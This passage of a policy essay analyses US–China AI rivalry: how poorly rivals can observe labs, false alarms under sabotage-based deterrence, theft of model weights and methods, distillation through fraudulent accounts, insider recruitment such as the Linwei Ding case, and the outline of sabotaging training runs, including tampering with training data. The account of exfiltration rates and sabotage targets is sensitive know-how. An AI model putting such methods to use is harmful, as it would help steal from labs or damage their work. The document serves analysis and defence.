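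In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold thinks China may be able to watch American labs more easily than the United States can watch Chinese ones. Security at American labs is lax, while leading Chinese firms have close ties to a government that faces few limits on surveillance at home. But Chinese firms increasingly release open models, which anyone can examine.

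A rival can probably track a company's progress more easily than a secret state programme's, but only after a delay that the company largely controls. Tracking could become harder if the lab expected sabotage, because it would then have good reason to publish less.

### Missed breakthroughs and false alarms

Arnold uses these gaps to criticise MAIM, the proposal to deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The threat works only if rivals can tell when someone is making such a bid, and he expects two kinds of error. Rivals may miss a breakthrough and let the other side become dominant, or they may mistake ordinary work for a breakthrough and attack a project that posed no threat. In his example, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and act on their sabotage plans, but China is only preparing a national cloud computing service.

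He gives four reasons to expect such errors:

- Chips and data centres are imperfect measures of progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors.
- A lab may make a breakthrough and use it before spies can confirm it.
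- Many labs share the work, some across several sites.
- Spying itself raises tension, since someone who can measure a lab's progress may also be able to steal its methods.

An invented example shows how common false alarms could be. A rival thinks there is a 5% chance that a lab is months from decisive capability. It watches for a warning sign, such as the lab holding back its new models, which appears in 80% of cases where a lab is that close and 15% of cases where it isn't. Out of 1,000 such situations, the lab is that close in 50, and the sign appears in 40 of them. The sign also appears in about 143 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 183 alarms, or about 22%, are correct.

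The sign is still informative. It raises the rival's estimate from 5% to 22%, and its absence lowers the estimate to about 1%. In the earlier example of when to act, covert sabotage was worthwhile once the risk of disaster passed 2%. If the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a dominant host would destroy it, that risk is 1.5% before the sign and 6.6% after it. So a sign that is probably a false alarm is enough to justify sabotage, though not a military strike, which required a risk above 40%.

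The rival could use a stricter test. If the sign appeared in 60% of true cases and 3% of false ones, an alarm would be right about half the time, but the rival would miss 40% of real breakthroughs instead of 20%. A government that regards a missed breakthrough as fatal will prefer the looser test despite its false alarms. With quarterly, independent checks over two years, the looser test would have a 73% chance of producing at least one false alarm about a lab doing nothing unusual.

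Looking for several signs helps if they are independent. With the original error rates, a second sign would raise the 22% to 60%, and a third would raise it to 89%. But several signs with the same cause are little better evidence than one. For example, a lab that wins many new customers will buy chips, use more power and hire staff at the same time, without being any nearer to decisive capability.

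Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. They reply that this problem exists with or without MAIM, because in any race to superintelligence a frightened government that can't see into a rival's lab may attack early. They think MAIM would make an early attack less likely, because it calls for verification and for responses that escalate in steps. They also note that, in most projections, recursive self-improvement would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

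False alarms are a problem for any government watching a rival's lab, whether or not it follows MAIM. But a policy of preparing sabotage and using it when a certain sign appears depends far more on that sign being reliable than a policy of waiting does. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, worry that a regime of threatened sabotage stays stable only while rivals can see a great deal of each other's projects. Responding in steps helps if the first step is mild, because an alarm that is right 22% of the time justifies asking the host government what is going on but not wrecking a data centre.

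### What inspection could add

The host's answer would be more useful to the rival if the rival could check it. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight sets of proposals for verifying international agreements on AI and divided verification into three tasks. Inspectors must stop known data centres from breaking the rules, make sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and find any hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think the first two tasks look technically feasible. Very few companies can make the chips, and inspectors could shut down a site as a last resort.

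Rivals have the most trouble finding hidden sites. Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, which is enough to power some 10,000 H100-equivalents. That threshold rests on one study, whose software found every site in its sample above 10 MW and none below it. At about 1 MW, a data centre's cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and at about 0.1 MW the whole site fits in a 12-metre container.

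An owner who deliberately concealed a data centre might hide a much bigger one, perhaps with as many as 100,000 H100-equivalents. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), disguising one as an ordinary industrial building would be easier than putting it under the sea. Even 100,000 H100-equivalents is less than a tenth of Colossus 2's computing capacity, so hidden sites of that size are a minor worry while the leading models need enormous numbers of chips. They would become a serious worry if better algorithms let a lab do the same work with far fewer.

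When an American lab's main sites are on public maps, a rival mostly needs to know what is running inside them. Proposed checks include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, devices that measure power and network traffic, and rerunning parts of a declared training run to confirm that the lab described it truthfully. These checks could reveal a large undeclared run, but they would be less useful for judging what a new method makes possible, which the lab itself may not know.

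Koopmanschap and Barten say the solutions to the first two tasks are unfinished. They don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or whether companies would accept the intrusion. Older methods are more readily available. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible within a year.

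Barnett and Scher suggest as a precedent the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory to gain confidence about military activity. But AI inspectors would also have to reach a conclusion within the "breakout time", the time a country needs to advance secretly from permitted AI to dangerous AI. If AI systems can already automate AI research, that time may be very short even with few chips.

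## Stealing the model, stealing the methods, and copying through questions

A government that can't tell from outside what a lab's best model can do might try to obtain a copy, which it could then test directly and use. People use the word "theft" for three different acts: taking the model's weights, taking the methods that produced them, and distillation, which means asking the model questions and training another model on the answers. The loudest accusations of 2026 concern distillation, which gives a rival the least.

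### What each kind of copying yields

Stolen weights are useful almost at once. According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a thief who has the weights needs only chips and the model's architecture to run it. The architecture is the layout of the calculation that the weights fit into, and the thief may be able to work it out from the weights. The thief can then remove the lab's restrictions, adapt the model to its own purposes and use it with nobody watching.

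The thief, though, needs as many chips as the lab to use the model on the same scale. If the lab runs 10,000 copies as researchers, a rival with a tenth of the chips can run about 1,000. The stolen copy also stays the same while the lab trains a better model.

RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that stolen methods, such as code and training recipes, don't give a thief a model to run but can improve every model the thief trains from then on. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain each year.

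Suppose a rival has a fifth of the leader's chips and is a year behind in methods, which is equivalent to having about a third of the computing power. Its combined disadvantage is about fifteenfold. Stealing the methods cuts this to fivefold, which is equivalent to tripling its supply of chips. The rival still needs the chips, data and engineers to train a large model. A government without them could only sell what it had stolen, or use it to fill a particular gap.

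A stolen method can stay valuable for years, or for only weeks if the thief's own researchers might soon have found it anyway or somebody finds something better. Even a rival that steals everything will fall behind again if its own research is slower. If it draws level with the lab and then progresses half as fast, it will be six months behind after a year.

Distillation requires more work from the copier, which must already have a decent model and the chips to train it further. The copier can train its model on the stronger model's answers, or use the stronger model to grade its model's work or write practice tasks. The resulting model imitates selected abilities, such as programming, but the copier doesn't get the original weights or the lab's code.

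Distillation also works only on a model that answers outsiders' questions. No rival could have distilled Mythos in the ordinary way during the six weeks when only Anthropic's staff could use it. The method is therefore weakest in the situation a rival state fears most, when a lab keeps a decisive system entirely to itself.

These categories are easy to confuse. RAND's 2024 list of 38 ways to steal weights includes distillation, although a distiller never obtains the weights. The difference between stealing weights and stealing methods may shrink as AI takes over more research, because someone who stole a model that could design its own successor would have much of what they needed to build it, apart from the chips.

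### RAND's attackers and security levels

Much of the debate about lab security uses a scheme from RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts. The scheme sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC), according to the people, time and money behind them. Its five security levels (SL) describe the protection needed against each class.

| Attacker | Resources for one operation | Example | Protection |
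|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hacker working alone | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with good access | Criminal group, disgruntled employee | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's help | Routine operation by a leading intelligence agency | SL4 |
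| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with a state's help | Top priority of one of the most capable states | SL5 |

RAND claims less for the higher security levels in the table. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" OC3 attackers, but an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. RAND's experts also agreed much more about what weaker attackers could do than about what states could do, so the higher levels rest on more guesswork.

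Stealing a model can cost a state far less than training one. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, about eight times the maximum budget of an OC4 operation. The saving would be even larger in practice, because an intelligence agency already employs the hackers and owns their tools. The state can also keep trying, since RAND thinks the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If each attempt on a lab had a 5% chance of success, and the attempts were independent, 20 of them would give the state a 64% chance of at least one success.

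### How well the labs protect themselves

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and lists model weight security as a common element. The policies differ on which attackers the companies aim to keep out.

Anthropic designed the security measures in its "ASL-3" safeguards, introduced in May 2025, to protect weights against attackers other than states. Its policy at the time promised protection against states later, once its models could dramatically speed up AI progress. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a forum post about the companies' plans, called Anthropic the only company that said it wanted to protect against states, but judged that it wasn't on track to do so in time. Google DeepMind planned for security no higher than SL4, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost.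 OpenAI had not yet written its standard.

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the ASL-3 safeguards continue and must now cover insiders as well. The company also recommends, without binding itself or anyone else, that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and it refers to RAND's SL4.

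*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the security of labs' internal models, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. That is an outside estimate, but it fits Anthropic's stated aims. If it's right, the labs can probably stop a criminal gang, but a determined intelligence service has a good chance of getting in.

The known security failures of recent years required far less than the capabilities of an intelligence service. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned private details of its technology, which counts as a theft of methods. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that in March 2026 security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files at public web addresses, including a draft announcement of Mythos. In April an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access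 to reach Mythos on the day Anthropic opened it to selected partners. This let the group use the model, which is very different from having its weights.

No theft of a leading closed model's weights has been publicly confirmed. RAND counted one case, "and arguably two", in which somebody irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. The models were Meta's Llama, leaked in 2023, and one by the French company Mistral, whose leak came to light in January 2024. Neither case resembled a foreign intelligence operation. Meta had already given Llama to outside researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

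The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring. According to RAND, most advanced, persistent hacking campaigns attributed to states run for years before they are discovered, and its national security interviewees said the public never hears of the vast majority. CNN reports that Google's threat intelligence staff warned in September 2026 that hackers with various motives were increasingly targeting AI models and source code.

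Stronger protection may be possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for SL5 data centers that could run trained models, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt at a common standard. The RAND design would limit outside connections and freeze the software, which is awkward for a company that sells its model over the internet and changes it often.

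Methods are even harder to protect, because they are spread across code, documents, screens and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some of the most valuable ideas could leak through an overheard phone call. They describe isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication for the highest levels of security. Some of this might be impossible without a government's help. They also expect these measures to slow research down, so a lab that adopted them alone would risk losing its lead to a less careful competitor.

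The incidents also suggest that it is easier to get in through contractors and staff than through the most sophisticated hacking. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human intelligence, which covers bribes, blackmail and careless talk, as the most serious threat to a lab's methods.

### Why the size of the file matters

Model weights take up a lot of space, which is a great advantage for the defender. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits.

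At 1 gigabit (one billion bits) a second, copying it out takes 8,000 seconds, or just over two hours. At 10 megabits (ten million bits) a second, it takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days, which would give security staff much more time to notice the theft.

A lab can therefore defend its weights by limiting how much data leaves the computers that hold them. In 2025, Anthropic described controls that detect unusual outgoing traffic and can block it. The company expected eventually to set the limits so low that a thief who had taken over much of its network would still struggle to copy the weights undetected.

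A thief could copy the model slowly enough to stay below the limit, but the model would lose value during the copying. At 1 megabit a second, the theft would take about 93 days. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so even a thief that started on the day the lab finished the model would have the full copy for only about four weeks before anyone could download something as good.

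The limit has gaps. A lab has to move weights between its own sites and load them onto the machines that serve customers, so it can't lock them in one room. Someone can also carry the weights out on a storage device without using the network. Smaller models take less time to copy, and labs keep finding ways to do more with fewer parameters.

Traffic limits don't help against the other kinds of copying. A training recipe may fit into a few pages. Distillers collect answers that the lab deliberately sends out as its product, through the same channel paying customers use, and text is compact. If 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at four bytes each, the total would be 64 gigabytes, about a sixteenth of the size of the weights in the example.

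### The distillation dispute

American labs have complained about distillation since early 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in February 2026 that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers.

The most detailed account came from a competitor, Anthropic. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and says the three companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

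Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the total. Its exchanges may have been valuable despite their small number, because it had Claude write out step-by-step reasoning and grade answers, both useful for training. It also asked Claude to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders in ways that would get past a censor.

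MiniMax's campaign shows how quickly distilled abilities become outdated. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic caught the campaign while MiniMax was still training the model the campaign was meant to improve.

Anthropic says it identified each company with "high confidence". It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matched technical data on Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff, and in some cases had confirmation from other companies. This evidence is fairly specific, but the post doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for much of it.

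The company also has a stake in the conclusion. It supports American controls on exporting advanced chips to China, and impressive Chinese models had made those controls look ineffective. Anthropic argues that the models depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American ones, and that distillation on this scale itself needs advanced chips. This could well be true, but the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much of a Chinese model's ability came from Claude. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success at least partly to better algorithms.

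Fortune (2026) questioned where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Labs routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and American companies have also copied one another. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* cites OpenAI's statement that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train models at his company, xAI. The Chinese campaigns differ in their scale, their use of false accounts and their evasion of a regional ban.

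The White House took up the issue in a memo in April. On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies allege that the six have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the "core" of their development strategy.

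Some of the allegations concern recent models. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by midyear.

Parts of the advisory are careless. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. They include Claude Sonnet 4.5 among those models, but Anthropic didn't release it until September 2025, long after R1 came out. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which may explain part of the confusion, but the dates can't be right. The agencies also say Moonshot exploited GPT-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download.

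The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the value of the distilled data. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that DeepSeek itself had said the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research. They cite analysts who put the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million.

These errors make the advisory a poor guide to how much any particular Chinese model draws on American ones. They don't refute the main charge, which several companies and three agencies support.

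China rejects the accusation. Its embassy in Washington called the American claims a deliberate attack on the progress of China's AI industry. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said that China's AI reflected its own scientific strength and self-reliance. As CNN quotes them, neither statement addresses the specific evidence about accounts. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has threatened sanctions against companies whose distillation crosses into theft of intellectual property.

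Anthropic and the agencies accuse Chinese companies of copying models through questions. Neither alleges that anyone stole model weights. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the copying, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered it. Six companies that want better products would have had a reason to distil American models even if Beijing did not fear American dominance.

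Labs can reduce what distillers gain. The agencies suggest checking customers' identities more closely and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. According to Help Net Security, a lab could also move suspects to a weaker model without telling them. A wrongly suspected customer would then pay for worse answers without knowing it. If a lab did shut out distillers, a determined rival would have more reason to try to steal the weights.

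### Whether a thief has less reason to sabotage

Open models are about four months behind, so a follower that steals a newly released model gains about four months, minus the time the theft takes. That is a decent commercial gain, but it probably wouldn't shift the balance of power. Stealing the model before release would help more. A rival that had stolen Mythos when Anthropic's staff first got it would have gained another six weeks.

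The four-month lead would matter much more during an intelligence recursion. If AI researchers made progress ten times as fast, a lab four months ahead would be more than three years ahead at the ordinary pace. Its weights would be worth far more to a thief than they are now. The lab would also be less likely to release anything that the rival could distil or download instead.

Theft could make a frightened government less inclined to sabotage the lab. A rival with its own copy of the lab's best model is less likely to be dominated by it. The rival can also test what the model can do instead of guessing from power stations and hiring. If the tests showed that the model was nowhere near decisive capability, the false alarm would end. And a spy with secret access to the lab's computers has a reason not to wreck them, since an investigation would probably end that access.

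The invented rival from the earlier examples faced a 6% risk of disaster, which it counted as a loss of 6 units. Covert sabotage would cut that risk by a quarter, preventing a loss of 1.5 units but causing a loss of 0.5. If a stolen model halves the risk to 3%, sabotage would prevent a loss of only 0.75, which still makes it worthwhile. But if sabotage would also expose the spying, and the rival values its continued access at another 0.5, the total loss from sabotage would be 1 and it would no longer be worthwhile.

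However, the theft could make sabotage more effective. A stolen model loses its value as the lab moves ahead, so a rival that has just caught up gains a lot by slowing the lab. If sabotage after the theft cut the remaining risk by half instead of a quarter, it would save 1.5, more than its cost of 1, and be worthwhile again. The rival might use the same hidden access for both theft and sabotage, and the host couldn't easily tell which one an intruder intended.

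Some rivals would find theft a better substitute than others would. It would reassure China more than Russia, which has far fewer chips to run a stolen model on. It would not reassure a government that feared a loss of control over AI, because a copy in another country adds one more place where the technology could go wrong.

This gives the host a difficult choice. Weak security lets rivals keep up and see what the lab has, which may reassure some of them, but it also lets in criminals and governments that would use the model for attacks. Security at SL5 would keep out most intruders and make covert sabotage harder. But it would do much less to protect a data centre from a missile, and a rival that could no longer steal, watch or quietly interfere would have fewer mild options.

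## Recruiting the lab's people

A rival that can't get into a lab's computers can still approach the people who use them. An employee can report on the lab's progress, copy its methods or damage its work. Which of these he can do depends largely on how the rival recruited him.

### Four kinds of recruit

The simplest approach is to offer a researcher a better job. This is legal and serves much the same purpose as stealing the lab's methods. American law protects a trade secret even if someone has only memorised it, but lets people take their general skills to a new job, and the two are hard to separate. A new hire can also say how far the lab had got by the day he left, but he can no longer sabotage its work from inside.

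A spy stays at the lab and works for the rival for money or out of conviction. He is much more useful for following the lab's progress than a recruit who leaves, because he can keep reporting. He can also steal from the lab or sabotage its work, though the rival may lose its source if he commits sabotage.

A government can also coerce an employee by threatening relatives who live on its territory, or by threatening to expose something illegal he has done. A coerced employee has the same access as a willing spy but more reason to confess, if his employer makes it safe. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that stolen personal data helps governments find people they can coerce. In 2015, for example, hackers took the security clearance files of more than 20 million American federal employees. The writer's company sells secure communications, and the article gives no example of a coerced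 AI researcher.

Finally, an employee may take material on his own initiative and look for a buyer or investor later. The rival then gets stolen methods without running an agent, but it can't choose what he takes or when, so he is of little use for sabotage or timely news. In one case of insider selling, US authorities say Peter Williams, a former manager at an American defence contractor, sold a Russian broker hacking tools meant only for the United States and some of its allies, as National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* reports.

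### Linwei Ding

The best-documented case at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential material to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year.

Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. More than 2,000 of those pages contained trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The secrets covered the design of Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer to train models. The charges did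 not concern model weights.

Ding's contact with Chinese companies began with ordinary recruitment. The Wire China, which followed the trial, reports that a recruiter in China started messaging him in August 2020 and later introduced him to six companies, with little success. In May 2022 he spoke to the head of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, and the uploads began the same month. In June Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800.

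He accepted, but by May 2023 he had left and founded his own company, Zhisuan, which told potential backers that it would "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. He did not tell Google about either company.

Google had sensible defences. The indictment says that it restricted the files to staff who needed them, logged transfers, and limited network access for employees travelling in China. It also had an automatic warning for when an employee's account was active in one place while their badge opened a door in another. While Ding was in China, an intern swiped his badge at the office, but according to The Wire China, Google didn't flag the mismatch.

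Google did notice when Ding uploaded more files in December 2023. He told an investigator that he had no plans to leave and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case. Three weeks later, somebody outside the company told Google that Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. Google searched his past activity only after that, and found the earlier uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

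### What the court found about China's government

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria left the theft convictions in place but acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts because the evidence didn't show that he knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

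The prosecutors had to show only what Ding knew or intended, not that Beijing had ordered or sponsored the theft. Chhabria had ruled earlier that the espionage law requires no such involvement, Courthouse News reported. The prosecutors failed because Ding took the files between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence of plans to work with state bodies came from autumn 2023. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that nothing at the trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

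By December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files to his own laptop, he had met with a state-owned company and applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai. A charge based on that download might have been more likely to succeed, but Chhabria said the prosecutors had never presented the download to the jury as a theft. So the acquittal does not settle what Ding intended by the end of 2023.

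On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, but the judge thought that too lenient for a "systematic and brazen" theft. Ding must also pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit reports the fine as $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports it as $2,500. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months in prison, according to *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, from the Vietnamese news site Soha.

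The Justice Department is appealing against the acquittal, and Ding against his conviction. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that had backed it, and on three companies linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry objected, saying that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

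This suggests that a state may not need to run spies inside foreign labs, but it is poor evidence that China runs them inside American ones. Talent programmes and investors eager for AI companies give an engineer a reason to bring something valuable home, even if no official asks him to steal it. A host country that looks only for foreign agents will miss such people. It will also struggle to know whom to punish, because the rival state may have given no order.

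### Insiders at chip companies

Staff at chip companies can help a rival get hardware rather than secrets. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that Taiwanese prosecutors have detained an Nvidia employee in a chip-smuggling investigation, and that American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China. If the allegations are true, insiders were helping to supply the chips that a rival would need to use stolen weights or methods.

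The older case of Peter Kim, a former Broadcom engineer, is closer to Ding's. Kim pleaded guilty in 2022 to theft of trade secrets. He took files before leaving Broadcom and consulted them while working for a Chinese start-up, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. Sentences of eight to twelve months are unlikely to deter someone who expects to found a successful company, especially if he plans to be in Beijing before the theft is discovered.

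### How much one recruit is worth

At Ding's trial the prosecution offered no evidence that he had passed the documents to anyone. An expert witness for the defence called it "very implausible" that somebody could use them to replicate Google's system or even parts of it. The defence paid for that opinion, but some of Ding's prospective employers had similar doubts. One company said Google's engineers might not adapt well elsewhere because Google's internal systems were so tightly integrated.

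Suppose a rival's methods are a year behind a lab's, so it gets a third as much effective computing power from the same chips. Suppose too that ten teams contributed equally to the lab's lead and that their improvements multiply. A recruit who brings everything his team knows would then multiply the rival's effective computing power by the tenth root of three, or about 1.12. That is equivalent to having 12% more chips, which is useful but won't change the balance of power.

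A rival that recruited one person from each of the ten teams would close the whole gap. If it picked ten people at random, some would come from the same team, so it would cover only six or seven teams and gain roughly a factor of two. A government that knows which people to approach therefore does better than one that hires as many as it can.

In practice, a lab's methods often depend on one another. If one team's technique works only with another team's software, a single recruit may be worth almost nothing. A senior researcher who knows how the parts fit together, or which expensive experiments failed, could be worth several specialists. But that knowledge goes out of date, and the researcher can't bring the lab's chips.

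A rival needs far less from a recruit if it wants information or sabotage than if it wants to copy the lab's work. In early March 2026, one well-placed person could have revealed that Mythos existed. Someone with access to a training run could damage it without understanding most of it. Spreading knowledge across many teams therefore protects a lab from being copied much better than from being watched or sabotaged.

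### Where the researchers come from

American AI depends heavily on people from abroad. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* examined researchers with papers at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The figures include university researchers and are based on where people studied rather than where they were born, so they are only a rough guide to who works at the labs today.

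Senior researchers also leave Western labs for Chinese companies. In early 2025 Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind to lead AI research at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI the same year and became chief AI scientist at Tencent, another Chinese technology company. Both hires were lawful, and an experienced research leader may well be worth more to a Chinese company than Ding's 14,000 pages.

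China can also train its own researchers. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston, 2025) found that more than half of the roughly 200 DeepSeek researchers it traced had never left China to study or work. For such a country, recruiting from American labs is a way to save time. A rival with few AI researchers of its own would depend far more on recruiting and would have less to offer recruits.

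Beijing appears to worry about losing people and secrets too. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials reportedly feared the travellers might reveal confidential information, or that American authorities might detain them as bargaining chips. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These are press reports about informal restrictions, so it is hard to tell how many people they affect. Such limits make recruitment and coercion abroad harder, but they cut researchers off from foreign colleagues and may deter good people from joining the companies affected.

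### Vetting and its costs

There is a good case for stricter security, because vetting staff and keeping sensitive work in separate compartments hinder the human spies whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' experts feared most. Compartments seem to have had some effect even on Ding. When he tried to open a batch of internal documents two days after resigning, Google's system blocked his access to some of them. But he had legitimate access to the files he took in 2022 and 2023.

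Security restrictions also hinder honest staff. If a researcher sees only a tenth of the lab's methods, a rival gains less by recruiting him, but he is also less likely to notice that another team has solved his problem. Employees who can't travel freely or discuss their work may prefer to work for a competitor with looser rules.

Monitoring everyone is difficult because there is so much activity to check. The Wire China reports that Google's software tracks six million uploads and downloads a day. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000, security staff would have 600 false alarms a day to examine. The mistakes in Ding's case were simpler. Google missed a conflict between his badge and laptop records, and an investigator who had already caught him uploading files took his word for the rest. Checking a suspect's past uploads before closing his case would take little work and slow nobody's research.

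Suspecting people because of their nationality is a much worse shortcut. A hypothetical lab has 1,000 researchers, 400 of them from the rival state. Three of the 1,000 are spies, including two of the 400. Dismissing all 400 would remove two spies and 398 innocent people, and leave the third spy in place. If research slowed in proportion, a year's work would take 20 months. This self-imposed delay of eight months is longer than the six that Delaney used to define serious Chinese interference. A nationality test designed to keep out Russians would also have missed Williams, who is Australian.

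The Justice Department's China Initiative, begun under the first Trump administration, led to a series of mostly failed cases against academics of Chinese origin, and the Biden administration ended it in 2022. The evidence of theft in Ding's case was strong, but Judge Chhabria still said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought it if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

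A rival state can also gain experts without recruiting them if the lab's home country drives them out. Qian Xuesen, an aerospace engineer educated in the United States, left for China in the 1950s, during the American anti-communist scare, and helped develop China's first satellite and first intercontinental ballistic missile.

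## Sabotaging a training run

Theft and recruitment help a rival keep up with a lab, while sabotage slows the lab down. The saboteur can hide what it has done or let the lab see it.

In *covert sabotage*, the attacker wants the victim to mistake the damage for bad luck. For example, the training run produces a disappointing model, and the lab blames a bug or a poor choice of method. In an *open cyberattack*, the attacker expects the victim to notice, although the victim may not know who did it. The attacker may even want the attack to be noticed, since it can also serve as a warning.

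The targets that Hendrycks and colleagues name fall into three broad groups. An attacker can tamper with the training data so that the model learns the wrong things, interfere with the computation, including the software, chips and unfinished weights, or disrupt the power and cooling that keep the chips running. Hendrycks and colleagues class attacks on data and computation mainly as covert sabotage, and attacks on power and cooling as open. A recruited insider could help with any of these attacks.

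### What a lab can restore

During a training run, the lab regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model's weights at that moment. If something goes wrong, staff can resume training from a checkpoint saved before the problem began.

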